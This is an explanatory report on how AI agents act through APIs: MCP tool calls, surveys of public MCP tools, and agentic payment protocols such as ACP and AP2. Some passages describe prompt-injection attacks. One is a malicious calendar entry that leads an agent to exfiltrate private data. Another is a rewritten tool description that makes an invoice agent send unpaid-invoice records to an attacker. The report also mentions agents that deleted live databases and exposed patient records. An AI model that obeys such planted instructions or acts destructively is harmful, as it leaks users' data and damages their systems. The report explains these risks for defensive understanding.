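# Real-world actions that AI agents can take through APIs: payments, cloud services, laboratories, messages and machines

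## How a language model comes to act through software

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take several steps towards a goal. By itself, a language model only produces text, which changes the world only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Tools pass some of that text to other programs, which charge a card, rent out a server, queue a laboratory experiment, dial a telephone number or move a robot arm.

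Many of the services that agents use are older than the agents. Companies built them for ordinary software and opened them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request an action from another. A shop's website, for example, typically charges a card through a payment company's API. In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance which request to send and when. With an agent, a language model chooses which function to call based on the conversation so far, as Anthropic tells developers in *How tool use works*.

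Here, a tool is a function that an agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. An actuator is a tool or service that makes such a change, for example to a bank balance, a server, an inbox or a robot arm.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a small firm wants its agent to send parcels, and a courier company offers an API for booking collections. The firm's developer first writes a description of the tool, with a name, a sentence or two of plain English on what it does, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs the tool accepts and which of them are required. According to OpenAI's guide to function calling, such descriptions go into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation. The model therefore receives the tool as text, and a long list of tools takes up room in its input. OpenAI suggests offering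 fewer than 20 at the start of a turn.

A user now types that the signed contract must reach a client in Leeds by noon on Tuesday. The model outputs a tool name and a set of arguments instead of a reply in prose, and the surrounding program wraps them in a message. In the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to agents, the message looks like this, minus some bookkeeping fields:

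```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_courier",
    "arguments": {
      "collect_from": "Unit 3, Dock Street, Hull",
      "deliver_to": "14 Mill Lane, Leeds",
      "collect_on": "2026-12-07",
      "deliver_by": "2026-12-08T12:00",
      "max_price_gbp": 25
    }
  }
}
```

No van is booked until the program sends this message. Anthropic says that the model never runs anything on its own. The program can check the arguments, show them to the user for approval, or drop the request. If it goes ahead, it sends the request with a credential, which is a key, token or login that proves that the caller may use the service. The model does not need to see the credential. The courier's system checks the credential and its scope (the limits attached to it), books the van, bills the firm's account and returns a result, such as a booking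 reference and a price of £18.40.

The program then adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again on all of it. The model may output a final answer or another call, perhaps to email the client the tracking number. Anthropic describes this as a while loop, in which the program runs the tool, appends the result and continues as long as the model's output ends with a tool request. An agent can complete a task from a one-line instruction in twenty turns of this loop.

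Calls in this loop often fail, and the format allows for that. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs these messages, distinguishes a broken request, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, from a failure inside the tool, such as a collection date in the past. The second kind comes back as an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, so the model can correct the date and try again. Retrying is harmless when the first attempt had no effect. But if the connection drops after the courier has booked the van and before the confirmation arrives, a second call may send a second van.

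The model also has limited information about the effects of its actions. Anthropic notes that it receives the developer's description and the result, but never the code that runs in between. If the description omits that the courier charges full price for cancelled bookings, nothing in the model's input indicates this unless a charge appears in a later result, which may never happen.

Developers can also narrow the model's choices. OpenAI advises them not to have the model fill in information the program already has. In its example, a refund tool takes no inputs from the model because the program supplies the order number. OpenAI offers this as advice on accuracy, but it also restricts the model, which can trigger a refund without being able to choose whose order it applies to.

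### What MCP standardised

Tool calling does not depend on MCP, but before the protocol, developers lacked a common way to attach tools. Anthropic said it released MCP in November 2024 because every new data source needed its own custom connector. Ten applications that each connect to fifty services may need 500 connectors. If they all share one format, each application and each service implements it once, for a total of sixty implementations.

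An MCP server is a program that wraps a service and offers its tools in the common format. The application that runs the model, called the host in the standard, connects to as many servers as its user wants. The host mainly sends two kinds of message. The first requests the server's list of tools, with their names, descriptions and schemas, and the second calls a tool, as in the courier example. Because the descriptions arrive while the application is running, a user can add the courier company's server and give the agent a new action even if the application's developer has never heard of the company. The courier company can write one server and use it to serve Claude, ChatGPT and any other compatible agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* compares MCP to a universal plug.

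The value of a standard like this depends on how widely it is adopted. OpenAI announced support for it in March 2025, according to TechTarget's *How the Model Context Protocol simplifies AI development*, and Microsoft has added it to several of its services. By July 2026, the protocol's maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

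The version they released that month makes every request self-contained, so that any of a provider's machines can handle it. As a result, the connection no longer links one call to the next. When a shop's server opens a shopping basket, it returns an identifier, which the model has to copy correctly into each later call. The same version lets a server answer a call with a question for the user. The database company Supabase wants to use this to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, or to check a query that would delete data.

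Connecting a stranger's tool has become easy, but knowing what it does is about as hard as before, because MCP does not ensure that tool descriptions are true. A server can label its tools as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or interacting with outside parties. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers stress that these labels are hints, since a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. By default, an application should treat an unlabelled tool as one that changes things, possibly destructively, and is unsafe to repeat. Many servers ship without labels, though, and applications vary in how strictly they honour the defaults.

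### Tools that perceive, reason and act

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered about 140 experts in January 2025 to work out how to classify agents' tools. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, sorts the tools by purpose. Perception tools bring in information from sources such as a database, a web search or a camera. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, simulations and memory, help the model work on the information it has. Action tools affect the environment directly. They let an agent log in, run code, edit a calendar, move a robot arm, telephone a person or deal with other agents.

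Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, adopts the scheme and adds a distinction between narrow tools, which reach one constrained environment such as a single company's API, and general tools, which reach an unconstrained one such as the open web or a whole computer. The two distinctions cut across each other, as Stein's examples show:

| | Perceive | Reason | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
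| General | Search the internet | Audit any website for accessibility | Operate a computer by mouse clicks |

General action tools extend an agent's reach the most. A browser can reach any service that has a web page, even if the service has no API. A command line, where the agent types instructions to the operating system, can run any program on the machine and call any API for which the agent holds a credential. Stein points out that ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive in three ways: through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login, or through a tool that runs code with the right access token. Removing the Drive tool therefore does little to keep an agent out of the files if the browser is still logged in.

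Narrow tools are easier to supervise than general ones such as mouse control. A program can compare the price limit in a courier booking with a budget before sending the booking. A mouse click at a certain point on the screen gives the program almost nothing to check, since the same click might open a menu or confirm a purchase.

Tools in the perception column are mostly harmless on their own. But what an agent reads may contain a prompt injection, which is planted text that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. The MCP maintainers discuss the programmer Simon Willison's warning about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to outside content and a way to send information out. Anyone who controls one piece of that content, such as an email or a calendar entry, can get the agent to read the private data and send it away. Researchers have demonstrated the attack with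 a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. A label on an email search tool therefore cannot establish whether the tool is safe, because that depends on what else the agent can access and do.

### What makes an action consequential

An agent can book a van or wipe a hospital's records, and these actions differ partly in the size of their effects. They also differ in reversibility, meaning whether somebody can undo the effect, who can, how fast and at what cost. A third difference is who bears the effect. A firm that lets its own agent waste the firm's money has accepted that risk, but the people whose records the agent exposes have not.

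Stein cites mistakes in which working agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. A company with a good backup can restore a deleted database within hours, but it can't undo the exposure of medical records once a stranger has read them. The patients also had no say in the deployment.

Existing labels capture only some of this. MCP's "destructive" hint separates destructive changes from those that only add something. An email adds a message to an inbox and an order adds a line to a ledger, so a developer could honestly mark both as non-destructive, even though the sender may be unable to take either back. NIST's list of questions for a risk-based classification comes closer, because it covers how severe the possible harms are, whether effects linger or compound, and whether they are reversible.

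To rate tools in bulk, Stein uses a score from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or finances, and turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100 for each occupation. Stein matches every tool to an occupation and counts scores above 75 as high stakes. The method is workable when there are too many tools to examine one by one. It is crude for judging a single action because it scores the whole occupation, combines harm to outsiders with harm to the employer, and doesn't consider whether the action can be reversed.

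### Action space, autonomy and complex goals

An agent's action space is the set of actions its tools allow it to take. Stein distinguishes this from two properties that people often confuse with it. Autonomy is how far the agent proceeds without a person's direction, and it depends on the system's configuration. The courier agent has the same tools whether the firm approves each booking or none. The ability to pursue complex goals, meaning to break a large objective into steps and adapt the plan over a long stretch of work, depends on the underlying model and the agent's memory.

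An agent can be high on one and low on the others. A voice assistant that unlocks the front door on command takes a consequential action with almost no autonomy. A research agent that works for hours with only a search engine has a lot of autonomy but can change almost nothing.

The separation is less clear for general tools. Two agents with the same command line nominally have the same action space, but if only one of the models can write a program that calls an unfamiliar API, only that agent can take the actions the API offers. Coding agents can also write new tools for themselves or other agents, in which case the model's skill directly enlarges the action space.

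### Knowing and causing

A model may be able to describe a task correctly even though its agent has no tool for doing it. It might list the steps for purifying a protein without error when its only tool is a calendar. An agent may also have the tools to take an action but lack the information to foresee its effects. With a command line, it can delete a folder in a second, even though the folder's name may give no sign that a payroll system depends on it.

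The knowledge-to-effect gap is the difference between what a model can correctly describe and what an agent built on it can bring about. The central question is how much that gap changes as more services and machines accept requests from software. If agents mainly lacked ways to act, each new tool lets them bring about more of what they can already describe, but if something else was limiting them, having more tools may matter less than it appears to.

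For an agent to bring about an effect that somebody intends, five conditions have to hold:

1. The model knows how to bring the effect about.
2. The agent has a tool that reaches the thing to be changed.
3. The agent holds a credential that authorises the action.
4. The agent and the service execute the action correctly.
5. Nobody, and no safeguard, blocks the action or undoes its effect.

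## Counting the tools that let agents act

No public record shows what AI agents do in aggregate, such as how many vans they booked last month. Companies that run agents can see their own traffic, and a few publish summaries of it. Tools are easier to count, because developers publish thousands of MCP servers on open platforms with a description of each function. A count of tools is evidence about only one of the five conditions for bringing about an effect, which is that the agent has a suitable tool.

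Stein's study for the UK AI Security Institute, published in March 2026, covers 177,436 tools that developers released between November 2024 and February 2026. It is still the most detailed account of what public tools do and how often people install them, although later counts include more tools.

### How the study collected and labelled the tools

Stein searched GitHub, where many open-source developers keep their code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (roughly a user's bookmark). Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, supplied about an eighth of the final set. The search produced 73,338 candidates, many of them documentation or unrelated code. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept only real servers with clearly described tools, which left 19,388. The model took each tool's name and description from the project's README file, so the dataset records what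 developers wrote about their tools.

The model then labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, following NIST's taxonomy. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) divides these purposes into eleven types, seven of which are types of action:

| Type of action tool | Examples |
|---|---|
| Authentication | Logging in, passing a CAPTCHA, using a wallet |
| Computer use | Clicking through an application or a website |
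| Running code | Executing programs, working with files |
| Software extensions | Calendar and social media APIs |
| Physical extensions | Robot arms, laboratory tools |
| Human interaction | Phone calls |
| Agent interaction | Sub-agents, other parties' agents |

"Action" is therefore a wide category in this scheme. It includes both an agent saving a text file on its owner's laptop and an agent telephoning a stranger.

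CAISI's second table sorts agents by what they may change and by whether they work in a trusted environment. A coding agent in a trusted repository and an agent that controls a whole computer both have full write permission, but the second also works with untrusted content. Stein's category of general-purpose tools covers much the same systems as CAISI's untrusted row: deep research, browser use and computer use.

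The model classified each tool by the kind of work it supports, choosing one of 12 broad areas of work, then a cluster of tasks within that area, and finally a single task from O*NET. It worked in stages because the full list of 18,796 tasks does not fit into its input.

To check the model's labels, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing its answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels, 78% of the servers' areas of work, and 72% of the labels for narrow or general purpose. Stein also reports Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. It was 0.7 for the perception, reasoning and action labels but only about 0.3 for the other two sets.

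The label for whether a server is general-purpose or narrow is much less reliable than the action label. Agreement with the model was 72%, but the model called about 21% of servers general-purpose, so a rater who marked every server as narrow would have agreed with it about 79% of the time.

Stein used monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, the standard package registries for JavaScript and Python, as a proxy for use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures, and those servers contain 42,498 of the tools.

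### Growth in tools and in actions

The number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, a 36-fold increase. Monthly downloads of the servers rose from 80,000 to 14 million over the same period.

Action tools accounted for 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. (Stein gives the starting share as 24% in a summary on the Institute's website.) The share rose more, from 21% to 71%, among official servers, which registered companies such as PayPal, Stripe and Google publish. Tools for particular pieces of software drove the early growth. Later, most of it came from tools that operate a whole computer or, like Microsoft's Playwright server, a web browser.

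General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, while their share of published servers stayed near 21%. The growth therefore reflects a change in what people installed, not in what developers published. About 94% of general-purpose downloads were of tools that can act, meaning they can change what they access, whereas 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow.

Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of tools but only 5% of server downloads. About half of action server downloads came from the United States, though that estimate covers only 528 servers on PyPI, whose users are mostly Western.

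Coding agents also write many of the new servers. Stein looked for traces of coding agents in each project's first month, such as a line crediting Claude Code as co-author or a configuration file for the coding tool Cursor. Such traces appeared in 6% of the servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, because code pasted from a chat window leaves no such trace. A published tool is weaker evidence that anybody needed it when a coding agent wrote much of it.

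### Finance and other high-stakes work

Most action tools fall in the middle band of Stein's stakes score, from 50 to 75, which includes occupations such as computer systems administration. But high-stakes financial occupations, including accountants and financial managers, have more action tools than the study's fitted curve predicts.

That comparison is loose, because the curve explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations. The score also depends on the last and least reliable step of the labelling, in which the model picks one O*NET task, which determines the occupation. When Stein compared two language models on these finer choices, they agreed less than 70% of the time. Some results also look odd. The study's example of a medium-stakes tool in worldwide use manages enterprise software, where a bad edit could do a lot of damage.

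The count of payment servers is more direct evidence. Here the model graded each server from 0 to 4. A server gets 1 if it only displays invoices, 2 if it creates a payment link, 3 if it pays through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, and 4 if it pays directly, for example because it holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, or about 8% of the dataset. The paper's chart labels the same figures as servers with any payment tools, so some of these servers may only create payment requests.

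This is a 34-fold rise, close to the 36-fold rise in tools overall, so payment tools seem to have grown at about the same rate as the rest. They are a concern because they are concentrated in cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

The Institute ran this monitoring with the Bank of England. According to the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its Financial Policy Committee has since asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority for further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets. In the response, the Bank warns that risks are likely to grow, potentially rapidly, as financial firms deploy more advanced AI.

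Outside finance, Stein found relatively few official servers for high-stakes work. The dataset includes tools for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and generating legal documents. But tools in high-stakes occupations typically handle the less consequential parts of the job, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. Hospitals and law firms may run more powerful tools privately, so the public count is a minimum.

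### Later counts

Researchers have counted MCP projects several times since February 2026, using very different definitions. In June, *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) searched GitHub for anything related to the protocol, then dropped projects with little sign of work or interest. In August, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) took a census of the official registry. *Exposed by Design* (2026) looked for servers running on the open internet. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) has the largest collection. It merged the listings of 17 marketplaces, removed duplicates and extracted the tools from source code.

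| Count | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Servers or projects | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | February | Starred GitHub projects and Smithery | 19,388 | 177,436 |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | June | GitHub projects related to MCP | 148,919, or 33,319 after filtering | Not counted |
| *Exposed by Design* | July | Confirmed active servers on the internet | About 640 | Not totalled |
| Kraishan | August | Official registry | 21,643 | Not held in the registry |
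| Tang and colleagues | October | 17 marketplaces, public source code | 124,267 | 1,328,233 |

The gap between 177,436 and 1.3 million tools reflects different counting methods as well as any growth over the eight months. Tang and colleagues included projects with no stars, drew on large Chinese marketplaces, and found tools in the code that a README might not mention.

Tang and colleagues also class only 15% of tools as software development, against Stein's 67%. Much of the difference probably arises because Stein has one category for designing, building and maintaining all IT systems, whereas Tang and colleagues have separate ones for infrastructure, data, security, the web and artificial intelligence. Whether most agent tools are for software work therefore depends on whether the definition includes tasks such as managing a database.

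The million tools also perform far fewer than a million different actions. Tang and colleagues sorted 953,172 of them into 58,915 capabilities, an average of 16 tools for each. Eighteen separate tools send an email through Gmail. A nineteenth would increase the total without letting agents do anything new, although it could help if the others broke. About a quarter of the capabilities had only one tool.

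Many tools also pass on actions that ordinary software could already request. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an analysis of 116 official servers by Mastouri and colleagues, in which 92% of the tools were bare wrappers around an existing API. The typical server exposed only 19% of the operations that its API offered. So even when a company has an official MCP server, an agent may be unable to use most of the company's API unless it can write code that calls the API directly.

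It is hard to tell whether growth has slowed. Chidambaram and colleagues found that new projects peaked at 4,026 in March 2026 and then fell by about 15% a month. But they counted only projects with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits (saved changes to the code), and recent projects have had less time to reach these thresholds.

Servers also change after being counted. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry and found that 51% had changed their advertised description, packages or internet address. In 370 cases, the server kept its name but its address moved to a different host. The registry does not store tool definitions, so changes to the tools themselves do not show up.

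Such a change can make a tool's label wrong. Microsoft describes an attack on an agent that handles supplier invoices. The maintainer of a tool for checking bank details keeps the tool's name but rewrites its description, adding an instruction for the agent to attach a summary of the company's last thirty unpaid invoices to each request. A classifier could reasonably have labelled this tool as perception because it looks up information, but every call now sends private records to an attacker.

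### From downloads to actions

The rise from 27% to 65% is evidence that developers increasingly install packages with which an agent could act. It does not establish that what agents do has changed.

A package's download count rises each time a computer fetches it, often because somebody is setting up an agent on a new machine. A developer who rebuilds a test machine every morning may add hundreds of downloads a year even if the agent never calls anything, while a firm that installs a server once and calls it thousands of times a day adds only one download.

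Stein also had to assume that each installation uses every tool on the server once. Suppose a browser server has 14 tools for clicking and typing and 6 for reading pages. Each installation counts as 14 uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads pages. If developers switch to this server from a search server that has two reading tools, the recorded share of actions rises from zero to 70%.

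On NPM, the top 1% of servers, 13 in all, account for 79% of downloads, and on PyPI the top 1% account for 43%. The headline percentages therefore largely describe the tools of a few popular servers. The modest rater agreement on obscure servers is less worrying because hardly anyone installs them, but mislabelling one popular server could shift the result noticeably, as Stein acknowledges.

Servers that run on a provider's own machines are mostly missing, because users connect to them without downloading anything. The ready-made connectors in chatbots such as Claude are mostly missing too. These gaps may be large. Of Kraishan's version records in the official registry, 36% list a remote address. The roughly 640 running servers in *Exposed by Design* are a minimum, and the paper cites an estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints from the internet-scanning company Censys.

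Companies' internal tools are even harder to observe. For example, Microsoft's invoice agent uses an Outlook connector and a server that lists the firm's approved suppliers. A company could deploy both without adding to the NPM or PyPI figures. Microsoft says some enterprise agents are moving from reading content to taking action, which fits the trend Stein reports, but it gives no measurements.

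Download counts also don't show what agents do with browser tools. A download of Playwright looks the same whether the agent goes on to test a developer's website, buy a train ticket or file a tax return. Half of downloads are of general-purpose tools, so this data doesn't show the purpose of a large part of agents' activity, and that part will grow if the trend continues. Stein suggests also tracking "skills", which are published instructions for using general tools on a specific task, but this would still miss tools that agents write for themselves as they need them.

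Usage data from other platforms provide a partial check on the kind of work involved. In Stein's comparison, computer and mathematical occupations account for 92% of MCP downloads, but 52% of the use of Anthropic's API, 58% of the text processed through OpenRouter (a marketplace for access to many companies' models) and 30% of queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. For Smithery, which counts uses rather than downloads and includes hosted servers, Stein puts the IT share at 65% to 80%, depending on the calculation. Package libraries serve programmers, so their download counts unsurprisingly exaggerate programming. These percentages do not identify which outside systems the agents changed.

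Blockchains are an exception to this lack of records because anyone can inspect their transactions. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a public register of agents' identities, 20,922 of which advertise an MCP service. Of 605 sampled wallets linked to such services on three networks, 445 (74%) had sent at least one successful transaction between January and the start of August 2026. The share was 91% on BNB Smart Chain but 40% on Celo, the network with the most advertised services.

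A published service is therefore poor evidence of activity, even where the activity is public. It is also uncertain whether agents were responsible, since a wallet's transactions may not come from calls to the advertised tool, and a person may have sent some of them. More than half of the transactions were contract interactions that Jin and colleagues could not classify. Their separate count of small stablecoin payments, 11.64 million in 30 days on one network, comes closer to measuring completed actions.

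Adding tools can also make an agent worse at choosing among them. Tang and colleagues gave a model, GPT-5.6-Luna, 100 tasks with an average of 15 tools each, and counted a task as passed if the model met at least 75% of its requirements. It passed 61% of the tasks with the original tools, 64% with 30 more in a plain list, and 54% with 50 random ones added. When the researchers arranged the longest list as a tree of categories, so that the model could discard whole branches, it passed 66%. Differences of a few points may be noise in a test of this size.

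## Buying goods with a card or bank account

To pay in an online shop, a customer types in a card number, expiry date and security code. A program can do this too, so shops and banks check that a person is at the keyboard. The shop may show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, and the bank that issued the card may text a code to the customer's phone. Companies introduced these checks to stop thieves who test stolen card numbers and resellers who buy up scarce stock, but a shopping agent working for an honest customer triggers them too.

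Angie Jones, vice-president of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which promotes open standards for agents, describes a friend who uses an agent as a chief of staff. The friend has to step in when the agent tries to restock groceries or buy school supplies, because shops' websites block bots.

An agent that gets past a shop's bot checks still needs a way to pay, preferably without the customer's card number, because an agent that holds the full number can spend up to the card's limit at any shop until somebody cancels the card. A shop normally sends a card charge to a payment provider such as Stripe, which passes it through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuing bank for approval. When an agent places the order, the shop needs to know whose agent it is, and the bank needs evidence that the customer agreed to the purchase.

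### A payment token with limits

OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in 2025 so that people could buy things inside a ChatGPT conversation. The shop remains the merchant of record, meaning the legal seller that takes the money and handles returns. A purchase goes like this:

1. The agent picks a product from the shop's catalogue and asks the shop to open a checkout session, which is a basket on the shop's own system.
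2. The shop returns the current price, the tax, the delivery options and the total. If the user wants faster delivery, the agent updates the session and the shop works out the total again.
3. The user approves the order. ChatGPT then asks the payment provider for a token, a stand-in for the card that works only at this shop, up to a set amount and until a set time.
4. ChatGPT sends the token to the shop and asks it to complete the session.
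5. The shop charges the token through its payment provider and confirms the order, or declines it as it could with any other customer.

The token is a credential with a narrow scope, so a thief who copies it cannot use it at another shop or after it expires. The payment provider enforces these limits, so they hold even if the model misreads a price or follows a prompt injection on a product page. But the provider checks only the shop, the amount and the time, so it cannot tell whether the basket contains what the user asked for.

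### A signed record of what the user approved

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. These records matter most when the agent shops while the user is asleep or at work. The user's device computes the signature from the text of the record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has changed even one digit of the record.

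As AAIF describes AP2, the user first signs open mandates, which limit the checkout and the payment. These might allow the agent to buy one pair of size 9 running shoes for up to $100 before Friday. The agent then shops around and gets a final basket from a seller. Closed mandates tie the user's approval to that exact checkout and payment, and the companies involved can check them against the limits in the open mandates. Google's first version of AP2, in September 2025, used different names: an intent mandate for what the user wants, a cart mandate for the exact basket, and a payment mandate for the bank and the card network.

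AP2 runs on top of existing payment systems and doesn't move money itself, so the agent still needs something to pay with, such as a card token. The two designs can be used together, with the token capping what the agent can spend and the mandate preserving evidence of what the user wanted.

### Up to $100 for a pair of shoes

Suppose a user wants size 9 running shoes and allows up to $100, including delivery. The agent finds a pair for $86 plus $9 for delivery, a total of $95. Before it pays, a promotion ends and the price of the shoes rises to $94, bringing the total to $103.

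With ACP, the shop's system returns the new total, and a token with a $100 limit will not cover it. With AP2, the new total exceeds the limit in the open mandate, so the shop or the bank has grounds to refuse the payment. The agent can ask the user what to do or look for another pair.

A smaller rise is less clear-cut. If the shoes go up to $89, the total is $98, which is within the user's $100 limit, but the user may have approved a particular order at $95 and expect to pay that. Software that uses the $100 limit will let the payment through, while software that sets the token's limit at $95, or ties the closed mandate to the $95 basket, will stop it and ask the user again. Both protocols can support either behaviour, so the result depends on which limit the developer chose.

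| What happens | Token for this shop, up to $100 | Mandate for running shoes, size 9, up to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total rises from $95 to $98 | Payment goes through | Payment goes through |
| Total rises to $103 | Payment provider refuses it | Shop or bank can refuse it |
| Another shop tries to charge the user | Payment provider refuses it | Shop or bank can refuse it if the mandate names the shop |
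| Agent orders size 6 for $95 | Payment goes through | Shop or bank can refuse it if the size is a separate field that they compare |
| Agent orders a size 9 pair that is wrong for the user's feet | Payment goes through | Payment goes through |
| Shop sends the wrong box | No protection | The signed order is evidence for a refund |

In the fifth case, every signature is valid and the purchase is within every limit, but the user cannot run in the shoes. A program can check a size or a price against a mandate, but it can do little to check "comfortable on long runs" and cannot check a requirement that the user never mentioned.

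The table is also accurate only if every company carries out its checks. AAIF cites research from July 2026 that found 33 protocol vulnerabilities across three agentic commerce platforms. The researchers' attacks exploited weak verification in the payment flow and worked regardless of which model powered the agent.

### Choosing the right television

In November, Visa (2026) published a test of whether models can work out what a shopper needs. It gave 22 models from 12 developers 15 shopping tasks for products such as televisions, laptops and personal care appliances. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and pass rates for individual models ranged from 28.9% to 82.2%. Roberts (2026) reported in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that Gemini and Muse, Meta's personal agent, performed best.

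The simulated shoppers leave out much of what the model needs to know. In one task, the shopper wants a new television but says little beyond mentioning a brand that friends have recommended and a membership with one retailer. According to *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the test, the model has to ask about the budget, the video formats the set must support and whether the shopper plays games on it. If no product fits, the model should buy nothing. A model that picks a suitable product still fails if it hasn't asked enough to justify the choice.

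Each model attempted each task three times and, according to 蘇, passed all three attempts in only 33% of cases. The average pass rate was about 57%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of passing, a model would pass all three about 18% of the time. If each model either always passed or always failed a given task, it would be 57%. The result lies between the two, so one successful purchase is not good evidence that the next will succeed.

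The five models that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 68% of runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, which requires the model to uncover needs. The five most expensive models passed 65% of runs and the five cheapest passed 50%, a modest gain for the extra cost.

The model still bought something in about 54% of the failed runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), which retells a report by The Next Web. That is about 23% of all runs. The payment protocols handle these cases worst, because an agent that never asked about gaming will produce a mandate that doesn't mention it. Visa, which sells payment services for agents, has not yet extended the test to checkout and payment. Real purchases can also fail at those stages, so the pass rate for a whole purchase could well be lower.

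### Getting agents into more shops

ACP and AP2 both work only if the shop supports them. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), developed with Shopify and several large retailers and launched in January 2026, is meant to make such support easier to add. Like MCP, it replaces custom connections with a shared format, which lets a shop and an agent each find out what the other supports. UCP covers more than payment. For example, an agent can use it to get current product data and link the customer's loyalty account. It overlaps with ACP at the checkout and works with AP2 and MCP.

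Most of the web supports none of these protocols, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is for shops with ordinary web pages. It builds on Web Bot Auth, a draft standard led by the internet company Cloudflare. An agent using Web Bot Auth signs its web requests so that the shop can verify whose agent it is. Visa adds a signed statement of whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. A shop can then let a known agent past its bot filter while still applying its usual fraud checks. The signature does not prove that the customer wanted the purchase.

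With Mastercard Agent Pay, Mastercard verifies the agent and issues it a limited credential to pay with in place of the card number. Mastercard and Google also wrote Verifiable Intent, a companion to AP2 that lets shops and banks independently check the record of the user's approval. That record can be used across networks more easily than the agent's payment credential. Stripe, Visa and American Express have their own credentials, each limited to one company's network, and AAIF notes that nobody has published an open standard that works across them.

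For some time, Agent Pay consisted mostly of pilots. According to the research firm Forrester, Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they described as Europe's first live payment by an AI agent in March 2026. The payment took place in a controlled environment, and Mastercard said it was not a commercial rollout. Agent Pay gained a much larger potential user base that autumn. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported a broad partnership in which OpenAI will use Agent Pay, and Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said the deal "goes well beyond" that. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that OpenAI also introduced a Wallet in November, which connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets agents pay within limits the customer sets.

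Few agents identify themselves so far. Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, examined traffic on banking, gaming, technology and travel sites between July and September 2026 and found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). Arkose has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells tools for telling good bots from bad ones, but even a large error in the figure would leave most agents anonymous.

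### OpenAI withdraws Instant Checkout

OpenAI had already tried to handle the whole purchase in the chat with Instant Checkout, the feature for which it built ACP. It launched the feature in September 2025, and news came in early March 2026 that it was shutting it down.

Weak demand was the main reason reported. Forrester found that US consumers' use of Instant Checkout stayed low and flat throughout. Walmart said the conversion rate (the share of interested shoppers who go on to buy) was three times lower for products it sold inside the chat than for products that required clicking through to its own site. But the two sets of products were not the same, so some of the difference may come from which items Walmart offered in the chat.

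Shops also wanted control over the checkout, where they show delivery options, apply loyalty points and suggest other products. AAIF says the change gave merchants more room to run their own checkouts. Gap's technology chief preferred UCP to ACP, saying UCP gives merchants more control over the shopping experience. Walmart responded by putting its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. In a pilot, Sparky's users were reportedly about 70% as likely to buy as people who went directly to Walmart's website.

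ACP remained in use after the feature ended. Microsoft adopted it for Copilot Checkout in January 2026, and the fraud-prevention company Forter still recorded ChatGPT orders placed through ACP as late as November (*Agentic BFCM*, 2026). OpenAI shifted its emphasis to helping people find products, and most shops that have a ChatGPT app send customers to their own sites to pay.

### Shops that keep agents out

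Human Forward checked 200 websites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands do not let an AI assistant complete a purchase, 凤凰网 reports. Amazon has blocked Muse and sued Perplexity over its Comet agent. eBay, United Airlines and the department store chain Kohl's also restrict agents.

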